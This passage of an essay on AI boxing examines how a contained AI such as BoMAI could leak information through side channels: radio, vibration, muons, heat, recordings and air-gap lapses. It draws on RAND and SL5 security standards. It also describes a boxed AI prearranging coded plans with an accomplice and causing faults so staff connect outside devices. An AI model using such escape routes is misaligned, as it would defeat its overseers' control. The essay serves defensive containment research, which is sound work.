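Muons are particles that reach the ground from the upper atmosphere. The operator's body blocks some of them, so a detector outside might reveal where the operator was standing. Cohen and colleagues suggest either covering the outer wall with lead or trusting that nobody will put a muon detector nearby. But a muon of average energy at ground level can pass through about two metres of lead. A lining of ordinary thickness would stop few of them, so in practice the design depends on nobody putting a detector nearby to prevent this leak.

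A safety argument can reasonably rely on nobody listening for muons, because few people have a suitable detector, and they would have to set it up beside the room unnoticed. The same argument would be much weaker for radio or ultrasound, since an ordinary phone can pick up both.

### The operator, the computer and the reward

Cohen and colleagues' limit of X bits applies to the operator because they believe BoMAI can affect the outside world only by getting that person to act for it, knowingly or not. They do not calculate a limit for the computer, which uses more power than a person and can produce faster and more regular signals. The noise in the support wouldn't hide the computer's vibrations, because the computer is in the inner concrete box, on the far side of that noise. Engineers would therefore have to repeat the analysis for whatever holds up the concrete box. They would also have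 to choose a cage that blocks a computer's radio frequencies.

Heat would be easier to contain, at least for short sessions. In the online discussion, one of the designers said the room would have no cooling except perhaps some ice on the floor. A person and a 300-watt computer give off about 400 watts, enough to melt about 4.3 kilograms of ice in an hour. Enough ice could therefore absorb several hours of heat without a cooling pipe through the walls, which would give the AI another route out.

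The room is only part of the safety case. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) reproduces Bostrom's list of ways to control an AI, which treats boxing, incentives and automatic shutdown as separate methods. Cohen and colleagues use all three. BoMAI acts to maximize its reward in the current session, and opening the door ends the session with no further reward. Its reward would be fixed before it could affect anything outside, so it would have no reason to seek power there.

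They prove that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI will probably plan in this way after enough sessions. One assumption is that a model of the world needs more memory if it includes the AI's effects outside the room. They have only informal arguments about its behaviour before then. The algorithm also needs far too much computation for anyone to run.

The incentive argument requires the room to stay sealed only until the session ends. Decoding a recorded signal a year later could not change the reward BoMAI had already received. But an AI with longer-term goals might still care whether someone decoded its signal later.

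### What security standards assume

TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on emissions that give away secrets, and for the standards that limit those emissions. The standards were a response to spying, so they were written on the assumption that someone hostile is listening. Engineers who follow them only need to find out how strong the emissions are outside the protected area, not whether a spy is there.

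RAND (2024) sets out five security levels for protecting AI model weights from theft. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state hackers. It includes protection against the simplest TEMPEST attacks, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, and a ban on devices near the computers that hold the weights. Level 5 is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. It adds a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, regular device inspections and stronger measures against side channels, such as added noise. RAND concluded that level 5 was not yet achievable.

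Even the air gap may be less reliable than operators assume. RAND reports that many secret government networks automatically test whether they can communicate with the Internet. One expert told the researchers that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. This is one person's figure, and it isn't clear how many networks it covers. But if highly protected networks are sometimes connected by mistake, an AI company should not assume that its own air gap will hold.

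*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed requirements. The first draft assumes an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Computers that handle protected models must be in enclosed areas with radio shielding, soundproofing and filtered power. The draft bans windows and wireless devices. Two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and they must escort everyone else.

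These rules weaken the signal and keep receivers away, so they would also help against a boxed AI. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned AI as a form of insider threat if it tries to copy itself out, and they expect defences against it to overlap substantially with defences against states. The draft contains no measures specifically for this threat.

The draft requires extra shielding around the computers that process the model's weights. These computers run only approved code. Research programs written by an AI run on other computers, inside the shielded area but outside that inner zone. This makes sense if the aim is to stop a spy from stealing the weights. But an AI that wanted to send a signal would find it easiest on the computers where it could run its own code, so those might need the extra shielding too.

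### Why an absent listener is harder to verify

Shielding is a property of the box, and operators can test it. They can put a transmitter inside, measure the signal outside, and repeat the test every month. Cohen and colleagues' pressure sensors check the vacuums continuously.

There is no similar test for the absence of a listener. A receiver can work without transmitting anything, so operators can't reliably find one by scanning for radio signals. They have to search the area, and they can rule out a receiver only in the places they searched and at the time they searched them. Somebody can bring in a phone in a minute, whereas a shielded building takes years to plan, as Thiergart and colleagues point out.

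Shielding has limits too. Schneier on Security's *Jumping Air Gaps* (2018) reports that Guri's research group extracted data from an air-gapped computer inside a Faraday cage. MIRI notes that the lowest radio frequencies can pass through such cages, although they carry little information.

A cage also weakens a signal without removing it. Suppose a wall cut the radio power from the video cable in Sun and colleagues' experiment by a factor of a million. In free space, the range would fall from 87.5 metres to about 9 centimetres. But channel capacity is nearly proportional to power when a signal is very weak, so a receiver that stayed at 87.5 metres might in principle still get a millionth of the original rate, which was at most about 180 bits per second. It could then collect up to about 16 bits a day, or a 256-bit key in just over two weeks.

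Only a prepared listener could do this. In this example, the shielding limits how much an expert can collect, and if no expert is listening, even that small amount is useless to the AI.

A sender can do much more with a few bits if the receiver has already agreed on their meaning. With 10 bits, a sender can select one of 1,024 plans that somebody outside has already prepared. Without such an agreement, 10 bits are barely enough for one letter. So a limit on the number of bits is reassuring only if operators also have some idea of what the AI could have arranged beforehand.

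Anyone who wants to rely on an absent listener therefore has to control several things besides the box itself.

| What to control | How a listener could appear | What the operators could do |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Somebody brings in a phone, watch or laptop | Ban devices and search people at the door |
| Neighbours | A nearby office installs new sensors or radio equipment | Control the surrounding rooms and inspect them regularly |
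| Visitors | A technician comes to repair a fault | Escort visitors and keep repair equipment permanently in the room |
| Time | Somebody records the signal now and decodes it later | Keep recording equipment out of range |
| Earlier access | The AI left a program or account outside before the operators sealed the box | Check what it could reach and close any accounts it used |

Recordings are a particular problem because they can invalidate the argument long after the operators made it. Recording one 125 kHz radio channel for a year produces about 7.9 terabytes, which fits on a single large hard disk. Somebody who cannot read the signal today could keep the disk until they learn the code or have a more capable AI to decode it. The operators can change a leaked password before then, but they cannot make leaked research secret again. They would therefore have to show that nobody was recording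 at the time, not just that nobody could decode the signal.

### The value of a second barrier

Removing possible listeners is useful even though their absence is hard to verify. *AI Boxing (Containment)* similarly says that boxing in general "may add some degree of safety". A ban on phones takes little effort and removes many possible receivers, even if one person in a hundred forgets to hand theirs in. Operators can't avoid relying on imperfect precautions, since Faraday cages also leak.

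How much a second barrier adds depends on whether it fails at the same time as the first. Suppose the door of a shielded room is open 1% of the time, and a possible receiver is nearby 10% of the time. If the two are unrelated, both happen 0.1% of the time, so keeping receivers away most of the time makes the room ten times safer. But if the door is usually open because a technician is carrying in a laptop, both could happen almost 1% of the time, and keeping receivers away the rest of the time would add almost no safety.

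For this reason, RAND asks for two independent layers of security at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Shielding and the absence of a listener should count as two layers only if no single event is likely to defeat both.

An emergency repair is one such event. RAND warns that attackers may disrupt an important service so that staff, in a hurry to fix it, connect a debugging device to an isolated system. A boxed AI might be able to cause a similar fault itself. RAND's level 5 puts security ahead of keeping the system running, for example by forbidding staff to connect outside devices even to fix a critical problem.

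### When to assume a listener

Whether to assume a listener depends on the decision the operators are making.

A worst-case analysis is usually best when designing a box for a very capable AI. The designers should assume that somebody nearby has an excellent receiver, knows the AI's code and will listen for as long as necessary. They can then calculate how much information could get out and decide whether that amount is acceptable. The result does not depend on who is actually nearby, so it stays valid if a listener turns up later, as long as the shielding still works and the assumptions about the AI's signals were correct.

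Assuming that a listener exists would make an estimate of what is likely to happen misleading, because the chance that one exists is often small. Suppose somebody has to receive a signal, decode it, pass it on, read it and act on it, and each step has a 10% chance of happening by accident. If the steps are independent, the chance of all five is 1 in 100,000.

However, a single accomplice could arrange all five steps. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has done so, that is 100 times the chance of all five happening by accident. Anyone estimating the risk should therefore spend most of their effort on who might want to help the AI and what it could reach before the operators isolated it, rather than on the chance that a stranger's radio picks up a signal.

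Operators with a limited budget may also have to choose between precautions, such as shielding the room or checking every drive that leaves it. They need to compare these under the same assumptions about the outside world. If they assume an expert spy for radio but only an honest employee for drives, they will overvalue the shielding. A spy could also use a drive, which holds far more data, and an honest employee might carry out an infected one by mistake. If drives regularly leave the room, checking them should probably come first.

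If no drives leave and the AI can run its own programs, shielding may be the better investment, particularly in a shared building where the operators cannot inspect the other offices. If the computer also controls a pump or a robotic arm, neither precaution would stop the AI from using that equipment, so the operators should deal with that connection before paying for shielding.
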